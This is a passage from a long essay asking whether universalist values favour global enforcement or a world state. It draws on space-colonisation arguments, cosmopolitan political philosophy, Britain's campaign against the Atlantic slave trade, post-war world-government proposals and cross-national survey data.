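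Another questioner pointed out that a civilisation that limited its own competitiveness could lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed, but guessed that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach. When someone said that his conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he answered that he wasn't departing very far from that.

He also conceded that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the most dangerous competitor from among all possible value systems, as his argument lets him do. Actual competition might never produce that competitor, which weakens the case for constraint.

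### How large is the locusts' advantage?

The researcher Carl Shulman, who used the locust label before Carlsmith, argues that good colonisers would expand almost exactly as fast as locusts. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can travel at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating those lives.

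A colonising probe already has to carry a vast amount of information, including an AI system and the designs for building more probes. Shulman estimates that adding instructions to create happy lives later might increase the data by a billionth and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

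The expansion of the universe limits how far the faster probes can get ahead, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe, even that gap in speed would eventually let them surround the slower probes and take everything beyond them. Selection also has less variation to act on than in biological evolution. Computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct the errors, so the Eudaimonians' descendants needn't turn into Locusts.

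The Eudaimonians would burn some resources early on, when a small gain in speed could win many more galaxies. Extra speed would gain them less and less as the universe filled up. A commenter on Shulman's essay agreed that a patient civilisation could do this, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human.

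In other work on space settlement, selection has even less time to act. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonists, each travelling a fairly short distance. *Space races* contrasts this with a long-range model, in which settlement takes few generations and limited resources. However, that model isn't optimised for speed, and the paper allows that competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies.

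So the Locusts may have no important advantage in speed. But Shulman's argument only shows that the Eudaimonians could keep up. He says that if the two civilisations divided the galaxies equally and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had them all.

### Defence in space

Keeping a galaxy also depends on being able to defend it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk personally estimated a roughly 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them easily. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20% of the future's expected value, assuming that everything is lost if attackers have the advantage and roughly nothing is lost otherwise. The commenter wanted serious safeguards if defence is weak, and also for as long as people remain unsure.

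The main reason to expect strong defence is that an attacker has to send weapons a very long way, while a defender who is already there can set aside a small fraction of the local resources and be safe from anyone who doesn't use far more. But the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and defending them would then take a lot of resources. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

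A Nautilus essay uses ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonising space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to similar arguments by Phil Torres. It calls his Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive", but agrees that any plan for humanity's future in space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously.

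Strong defence helps anyone who only wants to keep a share, but for a universalist it has the drawback of also protecting torturers. Another commenter pointed out that if a distant settlement began to cause terrible suffering, nobody could fight a just war to stop it. Once everyone had a galaxy they could defend, rules could bind only those who let the enforcers in. A universalist who expects strong defence therefore has less reason to fear conquest by locusts, but more reason to want basic rules in place before the settlers leave.

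### Why vacuum decay would change the case

All of this assumes that the galaxies survive. Some physicists take seriously the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state. If it changed to a more stable one somewhere, the change might spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Bostrom mentions the worry that a particle accelerator might accidentally set off this "vacuum decay", and reports that analysis puts the chance as negligible. That doesn't settle whether a far more advanced civilisation could do it deliberately. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate for defence put the chance that something like it is possible at about 40%, citing what better-informed people had said.

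If a group with a tiny fraction of the universe's resources could destroy everything within reach, including its own share, others could not protect themselves by building defences or holding a large share of the resources. Copying the group's strategy would achieve nothing, except perhaps as a threat. The loss would no longer depend on how much the group could seize, because even a settlement too small to win any war could cause it.

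Almost nobody would have an ordinary reason to do it, since it wins no resources, but a few might want destruction for its own sake or threaten it as extortion. In a universe with 10 billion independent settlements, a one-in-a-billion chance that each would set it off would mean about ten expected attempts, and one would be enough. This is Bostrom's easy bomb on the largest possible scale, and a comment on Carlsmith's talk likewise concluded that safety might require policing everywhere. Even if a remote settlement that refused inspectors were peaceful and well governed, the others would have no way to protect themselves from anyone there who decided to set it off.

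## Does equal concern for all people require a world state?

Some people have wanted a world authority because they believe every person matters equally, a much older reason than fear of catastrophe. If a distant child matters as much as the child next door, it can seem arbitrary that a child's safety depends on which government they live under.

Moral cosmopolitanism holds that every person counts equally, wherever they live. Institutional cosmopolitanism, which some writers call legal or political cosmopolitanism, holds that there should be a political authority over the whole world. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism*, breaks the moral view into four commitments: individuals matter ultimately, and nations or tribes matter only because of their members; each individual counts in the same way; no human being is left out; and everyone, not just a person's compatriots, should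 care how that person fares.

Moral cosmopolitanism is therefore a demanding kind of universalist value, because it is impartial as well as worldwide. But Pogge's definition covers only human beings, so it excludes the neighbours' concern for the torturers' animals. The example of the divided world fits the debate better if the torturers' victims are people.

Equal concern for all people doesn't logically require a world state. Someone can want every child in a city to have good care without wanting the city to raise them. Dufek (2013), in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, quotes several cosmopolitans who make this point, although he disagrees with them. One of them, Brian Barry, thinks it is consistent to count everyone's interests equally and conclude that a system of states with weak international authority would serve those interests best. Mikalsen (2019) also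 finds no necessary conflict between moral cosmopolitanism and a legal order of equal, sovereign states.

The argument from equal concern to a world state needs two more premises. The first is a moral claim that people should choose the political institutions that best serve everyone's interests. The second is that a world state would serve those interests better than any alternative. Pogge calls the second premise an "open, partly empirical question". It is only partly empirical because answering it also requires deciding which interests count. For example, a world state looks worse if people have an important interest in governing themselves as a nation than if they need only food, safety and medicine.

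### Why sovereign states neglect outsiders

The political theorist Luis Cabrera bases his case for a world state on the defects of sovereignty. Luke Ulaş's *Cosmopolitanism, self-interest, and world government* quotes him on the biases that he thinks arise naturally in a system of states. Leaders answer to their own citizens, so they have strong incentives to put those citizens first and ignore outsiders. States also judge their own obligations. If a rich country decides that it owes nothing to people whom its trade rules keep poor, those people have no higher court to appeal to.

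Ulaş argues that better values wouldn't be enough. He supposes that commitment to global justice is already sincere and widespread but that people are still partly self-interested, and he thinks their concern for strangers is too weak and unreliable to keep a world fair. Adam Smith observed that a humane European would be more upset by a small misfortune of his own than by the ruin of a hundred million people in China. Democracies give citizens votes and the right to protest and go to court, so that they don't have to rely on voters they have never met to keep imagining their lives. Ulaş wants people everywhere to be able to defend their own interests in the same way, through a global legislature.

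Solidarity has limits even within a country. When shipbuilding ended in Portsmouth, England, in 2013, more than a thousand people lost their jobs, reportedly so that shipbuilding in Scotland could survive. Knowing that fellow Britons benefited did little to console them. Ulaş infers that in a world of separate states, people who lose from free trade would keep lobbying for barriers even if they cared about foreigners.

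Lack of trust can also prevent cooperation. Ulaş cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people with the same sense of justice may still need enforcement, because each wants to be sure that the others will do their part. Suppose ten countries can eradicate a disease only if each pays 10, and that success is worth 20 to each. A selfish country will pay only if it thinks the chance that the other nine will all pay is above 50%. A perfectly impartial country counts the benefit to everyone, which is 200, so it will pay if the chance is above 5%. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of paying, the chance that all nine pay is about 39%, so the impartial country pays and the selfish one doesn't. If each has only a 70% chance, the chance that all nine pay is about 4%, so even the impartial country doesn't pay.

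A world state could assure each country that the others will help pay for a shared project by making them all pay, but there are other ways to get countries to cooperate. States eradicated smallpox by 1980 without a world government. Each country could also promise to pay once all the others had made the same promise. Such promises work less well when a project can go ahead without one of the contributors, because each country would then rather let the others pay.

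### Trade, democracy and pollution

Ulaş's argument about trade relies on a trilemma from the economist Dani Rodrik. According to Rodrik, the world can have any two of separate states, deep economic integration and democratic politics, but not all three. Deep integration requires countries to harmonise their regulations. If they remain separate states, voters in each country can no longer choose rules that differ from the common standard, which limits democracy. Countries that want to keep their independence and full democratic choice have to give up deep integration. To combine integration with democracy, they would have to make the common rules together, in some kind of global federation.

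Ulaş thinks cosmopolitans can't give up democracy, so they have to choose between deep integration and separate states. He grants that fair and reciprocal integration could help the world's poor, though he doesn't try to settle the economics. If it does help them, cosmopolitans have a reason to give up separate states. But a cosmopolitan who doubts that deep integration helps the poor can keep both states and democracy, so the trilemma gives her no reason to want a world government.

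One objection is that each state could vote to accept the common rules. Ulaş replies that if the vote is final, it binds later generations who had no say in it. If each country can vote again, the arrangement will always be fragile, because industries that want protection will keep pushing to leave. A world legislature could avoid both problems by changing the rules for all countries at once. But its benefit to self-government would be limited, because a country with 1% of the world's voters could lose every vote on its own regulations and might have no way to leave.

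Ulaş's evidence that economic and political integration support each other comes mostly from the European Union, and he admits that one case is not conclusive. He notes that leaving the union is far costlier and riskier than breaking a trade agreement. Britain still left in 2020, although no other member has done so since.

Cross-border pollution is a simpler case. Within a country, the government can ban a polluting practice, order a clean-up, tax the polluter or create a market in permits. No agency can do this worldwide, so states have to negotiate, and Ulaş finds the results on climate change underwhelming. Some regional carbon markets have had some success, but when he wrote, states had not agreed on a global emissions cap or a global carbon price.

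Suppose a power station earns its country 50 and does damage worth 100, of which only 5 falls inside the country. A government that cares only about its own citizens sees a gain of 45 and keeps the station running. Now suppose its voters sincerely care about global justice but, like most people, give themselves more weight than foreigners. They will close the station only if they give foreigners more than about 47% of the weight they give themselves. A world tax equal to the damage would close it whatever weight they gave foreigners. The foreigners could instead pay the country slightly more than 45 to close it and still be better off by almost 50, but each foreign country would rather leave the payment to the others.

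The "world government" these arguments support could be far too weak to count as a singleton. Ulaş uses the term loosely for an order with a sovereign executive, a global legislature or both. He includes arrangements that fall between a confederation and a federation, which is also where he places the European Union.

### An ideal without a route

Ulaş defends world government as an ideal and doesn't claim to know how, or whether, anyone could bring it about. He explains how self-interest could help keep a just world stable once it had a world government, but he doesn't give anyone a self-interested reason to create one. His arguments also assume that most people already accept global justice, which he admits is false today. A world legislature elected by today's voters might reproduce the biases that Cabrera describes, with blocs of large countries outvoting small ones. A universalist could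 therefore accept Ulaş's whole argument and still have no reason to campaign for a world government now.

In 1756, Jean-Jacques Rousseau praised the logic of a plan for a federation of European princes but thought that only a revolution could establish it. He feared that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the federation would prevent for ages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts.

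Dufek argues that the more a moral view demands, the harder it is to satisfy without a world state. If people's only duty to foreigners is not to harm them, they might fulfil it by following existing rules more strictly, for example by dropping protectionist trade barriers. Barry's view demands much more. He would tax rich people everywhere for the benefit of poor people everywhere, and he would allow international trusteeship over countries whose elites violated principles of justice. Barry expects national governments to collect the tax, and thinks the advantages of membership would help keep them in the scheme. Dufek doubts that this could work without a global bureaucracy and a political authority behind it, and notes that even the European Union had no common tax system.

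Whether Barry's tax could work without a central enforcer is an empirical question, separate from the moral question of how much people owe foreigners. If Dufek is right about enforcement, cosmopolitans who reject a world state would have to demand less for foreigners.

### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Immanuel Kant was a cosmopolitan in his moral philosophy, but he made the most famous objection to a world state. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he prefers independent states, despite the risk of war, to a single power that has absorbed the rest. He argues that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that the resulting "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and finally collapses into anarchy.

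Scholars disagree about what Kant was rejecting. Pogge says the passage is about a universal monarchy created by conquest. Elsewhere in the same essay, Kant says that states reject "what is correct in theory" when they refuse to join a world republic, and he offers a league of states as a substitute. Pauline Kleingeld also thinks Kant objected only to forming a world state by violence. Fang (2024) disagrees in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, arguing that a violent origin can't be what makes a state despotic, because Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence.

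On Fang's reading, Kant believed that every supreme power tends towards despotism, and that the main protection is a public that discusses politics and criticises its rulers. A world state would weaken this protection, because its decisions would be so remote and abstract that most people would lose interest in them. Kant also thought that the danger of war moderates despotism, since a ruler needs wealth to be strong and people need some freedom to produce wealth. The rulers of a world state would have no foreign rivals, so the danger of war would not stop them from taking that freedom away.

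Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Fang cites research finding that people participate less in politics in larger communities, though applying this to the whole planet is a large extrapolation. The argument about rivals is harder to assess. Competition between states may restrain rulers at home, but it has also led to wars, and a cosmopolitan has to consider the deaths on all sides.

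In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls says he follows Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife", as regions and peoples fought for their freedom. Pogge replies that we have learned a lot since Kant's time, and that the United States and the European Union show that central and local authorities can share power without endangering stability or justice. The American example is less reassuring than he suggests, since the United States fought a civil war. Both federal systems have also always had powerful states outside them, so neither shows how a federation would behave without rivals.

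Pogge also objects to how Rawls uses the argument. Rawls takes peoples, not individuals, as the units of moral concern in international affairs, and he cites the dangers of a world state as a reason to reject global standards of social justice. But if a world state would become a despotism, equal concern for everyone is a reason to oppose it and look for something better. Rawls would also let international organisations respond to grave human rights violations with economic sanctions or even military force, so a tyrant's neighbours could perhaps act against torture without first creating a world state.

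### Can sovereignty be divided?

Some objections to a world state come from cosmopolitan values. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that a world government could stifle diversity and competition, end the possibility of emigration and, in the worst but least likely case, become a global despotism. Emigration matters greatly to anyone who cares about individuals more than nations, because a persecuted minority under a world government would have no other country to flee to, as it may have now. But the right to leave is worth much less when other countries refuse to admit refugees.

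Other people accept equal worth but deny that it requires equal treatment by everyone. In *Cosmopolitanism and global citizenship*, Parekh (2003) says that helping strangers meet their basic needs is a matter of justice, not charity, but he rejects global citizenship in favour of a "globally oriented national citizenship". He also denies that duties to family and compatriots are just an efficient way to divide up our duties to humanity, because parents care for their children out of love, not as representatives of humankind. If he is right, some of what Cabrera calls bias is legitimate. This disagreement is moral, so evidence that a world government would run well couldn't settle it.

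Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, proposes dividing sovereignty among many nested territories and spreading patriotic feeling across them too. A town, a country and the world might each have the last word on different matters. Global bodies could enforce their decisions, but only on the matters assigned to them. Pogge (1997), in *Europa y una federación global*, suggests that Kant might have endorsed something like this if he hadn't believed that sovereignty was indivisible.

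Whether this would be a world state is partly a question of words. Dufek quotes Pogge and Simon Caney as cosmopolitans who say they don't need one, while Ulaş calls both their proposals world government. The practical question is what happens when the levels disagree, for example when a country refuses to obey a global pollution rule. If the global body can't make it comply, other countries lack the assurance Ulaş thinks they need. But a body that can force even the strongest country to comply has much of the power Kant feared. Federations often settle such disputes through courts and budgets, without sending troops, but this is easier when most people already accept the central authority.

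### Does justice need a sovereign?

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, rejects the cosmopolitan idea that institutions are simply tools for fulfilling duties we already have to everyone. He accepts some universal duties, including those to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights. But he thinks that members of the same state owe one another socio-economic justice, which includes limits on inequality, because the state imposes its laws on all of them by force and acts in their name. Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, a critique of Nagel, restates this condition more exactly, as the view that duties of egalitarian justice exist if and only if a coercive political authority exists to which they can apply, and the effects it imposes are attributable to the people it coerces.

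No such authority exists for the whole world, so on Nagel's view people in rich countries don't owe economic equality to people in poor ones. *The accident of where one is born is just that, an accident* (Kime, 2008) reports Nagel's conclusion that global justice requires global sovereignty on both the cosmopolitan view and his own. But cosmopolitans think the duty already exists, so the lack of a world sovereign leaves an injustice that people should try to correct. Nagel thinks the duty arises only once there is a sovereign, so global inequality alone gives people no reason of justice to create one.

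Nagel doesn't think dividing sovereignty solves the problem. According to Dufek, he thinks that a system of overlapping authorities would be unstable, and that without a coercive global authority the source of duties of equality would be unclear.

An awkward consequence of Nagel's view is that a rich country could avoid duties of equality by refusing to share a government with poor ones, though it would still have to relieve extreme suffering. But the view doesn't excuse torture, because basic rights apply everywhere.

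No evidence could decide between Nagel and the cosmopolitans, because they disagree about where duties come from. Evidence can help with other parts of the debate, such as whether states keep their climate promises without enforcement, or whether voters lose interest in distant governments. But until a world state exists, nobody can observe how rulers behave when they have no rivals anywhere, and by then it may be too late to act on what we learn.

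## Have people with universalist values in fact sought global enforcement?

If universalist values push people towards enforcement, some people who hold those values should have tried it even when people with parochial values would have found it too expensive. The most expensive known attempt was by Britain, which tried for about sixty years to stop other countries from shipping enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Britain did this as one powerful state, without any world government.

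### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. It did so even though British ships had carried 52% of the people transported as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies used slave labour to produce more than half the world's sugar. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly, but most didn't, and Britain then tried to "cajole, bribe, and, where possible, coerce" them (Kaufmann and Pape 1999, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*).

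International law protected merchant ships from search by foreign navies, so Britain needed treaties to search them. It asked each country for a mutual right of search, which would let either navy stop suspected slave ships flying the other's flag. A Court of Mixed Commission, with officials from both countries, would then try the ship and crew. Britain also wanted these courts to be able to condemn a ship that was clearly equipped to carry slaves but had none on board.

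Slave traders could evade the system by switching to the flag of a country that hadn't agreed to searches, often the United States. Between 1811 and 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic each decade. Britain responded by increasing its fleet off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. It also began to act without other countries' consent. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships, and three years later Portugal accepted a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban on slave imports.

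Britain was much more careful with strong countries. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but the seizure of French ships caused so much anger that Britain had to accept their suspension in 1845. French abolitionists came under pressure to distance themselves from the British. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, after a revolution. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862. So Britain could force the rule on Brazil and Portugal, but the strongest countries joined when it suited them.

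Even so, Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), the anti-slavery treaties formed one of the first international treaty regimes based on the idea of enforcing a humanitarian norm, by military means if necessary. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* presents a more cautious view of the campaign as a model, concluding that liberals should use force sparingly and that the alternatives are unlikely to be easy either.

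### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mainly from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied development aid (aid that the recipient needn't spend on the donor's goods) between 1975 and 1996.

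However, enforcement through diplomacy, courts and naval patrols cost only 0.05% of national income, less than a thirtieth of the 1.78% total. The largest items were the profits Britain gave up by leaving the slave trade (0.55%) and the fall in exports to its West Indian colonies (0.54%). (The items add up to 1.95%, perhaps because two of them overlap.) Britain would have borne most of these losses even if it had left the trade and let other countries continue. The total therefore mostly measures what Britain paid to stop taking part in a wrong, and is much weaker evidence of what it would pay to stop foreigners.

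The 0.05% leaves out the lives lost and the diplomatic risks, including war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. It also leaves out the extra £5 million or so a year that British consumers paid for sugar from 1835 to 1846 because import duties protected sugar grown by free workers in British colonies. Many abolitionists defended the duties partly because cheap imports would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. That was a sacrifice for people abroad, but Parliament equalised the duties in 1846, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year, close to their all-time peak.

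### Was universal moral concern the reason?

By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was wrong because everyone had a right to liberty. Yet Kaufmann and Pape find no significant group demanding action until the 1780s. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* likewise says that people learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing.

Kaufmann and Pape think the difference came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists, who stood outside the established Church. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery, and some people saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as the start of that punishment. The Church and the aristocracy also restricted the Dissenters' rights and sided with the planters, who persecuted Dissenting missionaries in the West Indies. The Dissenters therefore fought slavery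 as part of a larger effort to reform England.

The Dissenters never had a majority, but from 1832 they made up about 21% of the electorate, in a period when the two main parties were often only a few points apart. Politicians who cared little about slavery accepted the abolitionists' programme to gain votes or legitimacy. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues, but here the abolitionists conceded nothing in return. The abolitionists could also punish a government that resisted. In 1841, when ministers proposed to admit cheaper foreign sugar, 33 of their own MPs abandoned them and the government fell.

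From this, Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough on its own to make a society accept large sacrifices. But their definition of a "cosmopolitan" excludes some people with universalist values, because it requires cosmopolitans to respect the outlook of the people they help. The abolitionists fail this test because they wanted Africans to become pious Christians and docile workers. Someone can look down on African cultures and still care whether Africans are enslaved, wherever it happens. The Dissenters condemned slavery partly because it kept Africans, whom they regarded as God's children, from salvation, which is a universalist reason even if it is also a condescending one.

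Fear that God would punish England is a parochial reason, and it gave England more reason to stop its own slave trade than to search Brazilian ships. Some abolitionists did try to connect their own country's moral safety to reform abroad. The Unitarian Russell Lant Carpenter argued in 1851 that "either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us." Others seem to have been moved mainly by the cruelty. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade because it was inhumane, although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

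Parliamentary votes also suggest that moral beliefs mattered. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. This counts against the suspicion that Britain was secretly pursuing its commercial interests, but not necessarily against Kaufmann and Pape, because an MP could support the patrols on principle while also depending on Dissenting voters who had principles of their own.

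All this evidence comes from a single case, which Kaufmann and Pape chose because it was the most expensive they could find. As contrary cases, they mention that no state intervened to save the people of Cambodia and that the United States withdrew from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers. Universal moral concern probably helped produce Britain's sixty-year campaign, but domestic grievances, close elections and the world's strongest navy also helped.

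### The movement for world government after 1945

After the Second World War, several famous people called for a world government. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, list Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, Albert Camus and Jawaharlal Nehru among them. According to the paper, advocates at the time focused on nuclear weapons and the fear that a third world war might destroy civilisation. Concern for the world's poor and for climate justice became the main themes only after the Cold War.

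A Londoner who cared only about London had as much reason as any universalist to want nuclear weapons under international control, so we can't infer supporters' values from their demand for control. But the early movement focused more on the one danger that threatened its own members than on distant poverty or oppression, which suggests that fear motivated much of its support.

Fear alone did not sustain the movement for world government. Interest declined after the 1940s even though nuclear weapons became far more numerous and destructive.

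The most serious official proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the United States put forward in 1946 and which was much narrower than a world government. An international authority would control atomic energy, carry out inspections and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have required it to open its territory to inspectors while its main rival still had the world's only atomic bombs.

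The chemist Harold Urey, who had worked on the American bomb, declared the experiment a failure. Urey (1948), in *Time for Union of the Free*, admitted that nobody in the West really knew why the Soviet Union had refused, but he guessed that it couldn't allow inspections because they would reveal how weak its military was. His title points to a fallback, a union of the free countries. Such a union might have protected its members, but it couldn't have bound the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most.

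### Russell and the threat of war

By Hayhurst's (1991) count, Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control of nuclear weapons at least twelve times between 1945 and 1949. He later gave the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan as his reason for talking of war, but he had written in October 1945, months before the plan existed, that a cause for war would not be hard to find.

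Scholars disagree about what Russell was recommending. Many critics have accused him of wanting a preventive war that would force the Soviet Union into a world government and so avert a later war of total annihilation. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that he publicly supported a form of preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that he recommended only a conditional threat of war, meant to prevent one. These readings are closer than they sound, because a threat works only if the other side believes it, so anyone who recommends one has to accept some chance of carrying it out.

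Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell* recounts a 1948 speech in which Russell said that if Soviet aggression continued, it would be morally worse to go to war after the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb than before. He argued that the West would win faster, and fewer people would die, while only one side had the bomb. That advantage ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The same reasoning could tempt anyone who wants a universal rule and has a temporary lead over those who would resist it. It makes waiting look dangerous, even though waiting might also give persuasion time to work.

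Russell's position alienated people who might have been allies. Blitz describes how Russell and Einstein disagreed in 1947 over the roles of the two superpowers and the immediate steps towards peace. Bone reports that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, which had Russell as its president, voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war. Only 50 of the club's 422 members attended, so the vote is weak evidence of wider opinion.

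This case differs from the slave trade mostly in the balance of power. Britain could burn ships in Brazilian harbours without much danger to itself, but nobody could coerce the Soviet Union without risking the kind of disaster that world government was supposed to prevent.

### How many people say they want a world government?

Opponents of world government often say that the public doesn't want it, and many supporters agree. Ghassim and Pauli tested this assumption by surveying more than 42,000 people online in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and region to make each sample as nationally representative as online surveys allow.

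The researchers randomly divided respondents in each country into groups and asked each group about a different version of the proposal. One group read about "a world government" with no further details. Another read that people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections or other forms of participation. A third read about a world government with the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Other groups read about a government that dealt with the COVID-19 pandemic, or about a combination of these features. Respondents answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

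| Kind of world government | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

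Respondents were randomly assigned to read different versions, so the description itself must have caused most of the difference in support. With countries weighted equally, describing the government as democratic raised support by 19 percentage points, and describing it as limited to global issues raised support by 18. Including both descriptions raised it by only 21, so either one alone seems to have been nearly as effective as both. The COVID-19 versions are harder to compare with the others because Ghassim and Pauli used them only in 2021, in ten countries that didn't include the United States, Russia, China or India.

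People who supported a limited world government weren't necessarily asking for a singleton. The description gave that government real power over global issues but left the rest to national governments. It also left open whether the world government could overrule a country that disagreed about which issues were global. The wording makes it impossible to tell whether people liked the new power or the limit on it.

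A majority supported the democratic, limited version in every country except the United States, where 55% opposed it. Support was 56% in Russia and between 75% and 82% in seven countries, including Egypt, India, Kenya and Hungary. The American figure may be less reliable than most, because 31% of respondents there didn't answer, compared with 1% or fewer in every other country except Britain.

Support tended to be higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in weak countries may hope for more influence, while people in rich countries may fear having to share their wealth. Those would be parochial reasons for and against a world government. But the data cover only 17 countries, and wealth, freedom and power tend to go together, so these correlations can't show why people answered as they did.

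### Are universalists keener on global policies?

Ghassim and Pauli's results don't show whether the supporters had universalist values. The best worldwide data on such values come from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), which surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable local amount, between two equally well-off people, keeping none for themselves. In some questions, the two were a stranger from the respondent's own country and someone closer, such as a relative or neighbour. In another, they were a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world.

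About 26% of respondents always divided the money equally, while 17% gave the more distant person no more than a fifth. The average share given to the distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia.

These questions measure something closer to impartiality than to universalist values. A universalist who favours her own family scores low, and someone who cares very little about anybody could divide the money equally. Still, the answers have some connection with behaviour, since people who divided the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave the distant person nothing.

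Across the whole sample, people who divided the money more equally were more likely to favour reducing inequality, helping the poor abroad, protecting the global environment and accepting immigrants, but were less keen on a strong national military. This is some evidence against the idea that universalists want to enforce their values, although someone could oppose a strong national army and still want a global police force. Cappelen and colleagues didn't ask about world government or binding global rules.

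Universalism was also correlated with political views about twice as strongly in rich Western countries as in rich countries elsewhere, such as Japan and South Korea, and it explained very little about political views in poorer countries. So universalists in Kenya may not favour global institutions even if American or German universalists do.

The two surveys suggest that people don't need to be especially universalist to support a world government. India had one of the lowest scores for universalism but was among the countries most in favour of a democratic, limited world government. This comparison is between countries, so Indians who support world government might still be more universalist than Indians who oppose it. Testing this would require measuring both universalism and support for world government in the same people.

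Cause and effect could also run the other way, with institutions shaping values. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who had lived under democracy for longer tended to be more universalist, even when compared with others of the same age or in the same country. If so, a democratic world government might produce some of the universalists it needed. But the result is statistically significant only after the researchers corrected some answers that seemed to have been recorded backwards.

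Nobody in either survey had to give anything up. Ghassim and Pauli's respondents read nothing about taxes, soldiers or what would happen if the rest of the world outvoted their country. Of the 69% who supported the democratic, limited version, about two fifths supported it only "somewhat". People who somewhat support a world government that requires nothing of them might well oppose one that took 1% of their income. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept the losses that British voters accepted in the 1840s.

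## Can goods that everyone values be funded without a central power?

Someone who would never give 1% of her income to poor people abroad might still vote for a 1% tax that everyone has to pay. Her gift alone would hardly reduce world poverty, but the tax could reduce it a lot at the same cost to her. Milton Friedman made this point in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), in a passage that Forethought quotes. Poverty distressed him, and he benefited when it was relieved, whoever paid, so he thought people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did.

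Paul Christiano's essay *Moral public goods* gave that name to goods that many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for them, such as poverty relief or an end to factory farming. Nobody can charge people for the benefit of knowing that a famine is over, which creates a free-rider problem. Each person would rather pay her share than see the famine continue, but she would prefer that others pay for all of the relief.

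### A deal between a million galaxy owners

In a February 2026 paper for Forethought, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a far future in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself ("self-sims"), which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values ("consensium"), such as civilisations of happy people. Every owner values a galaxy of her own self-sims a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

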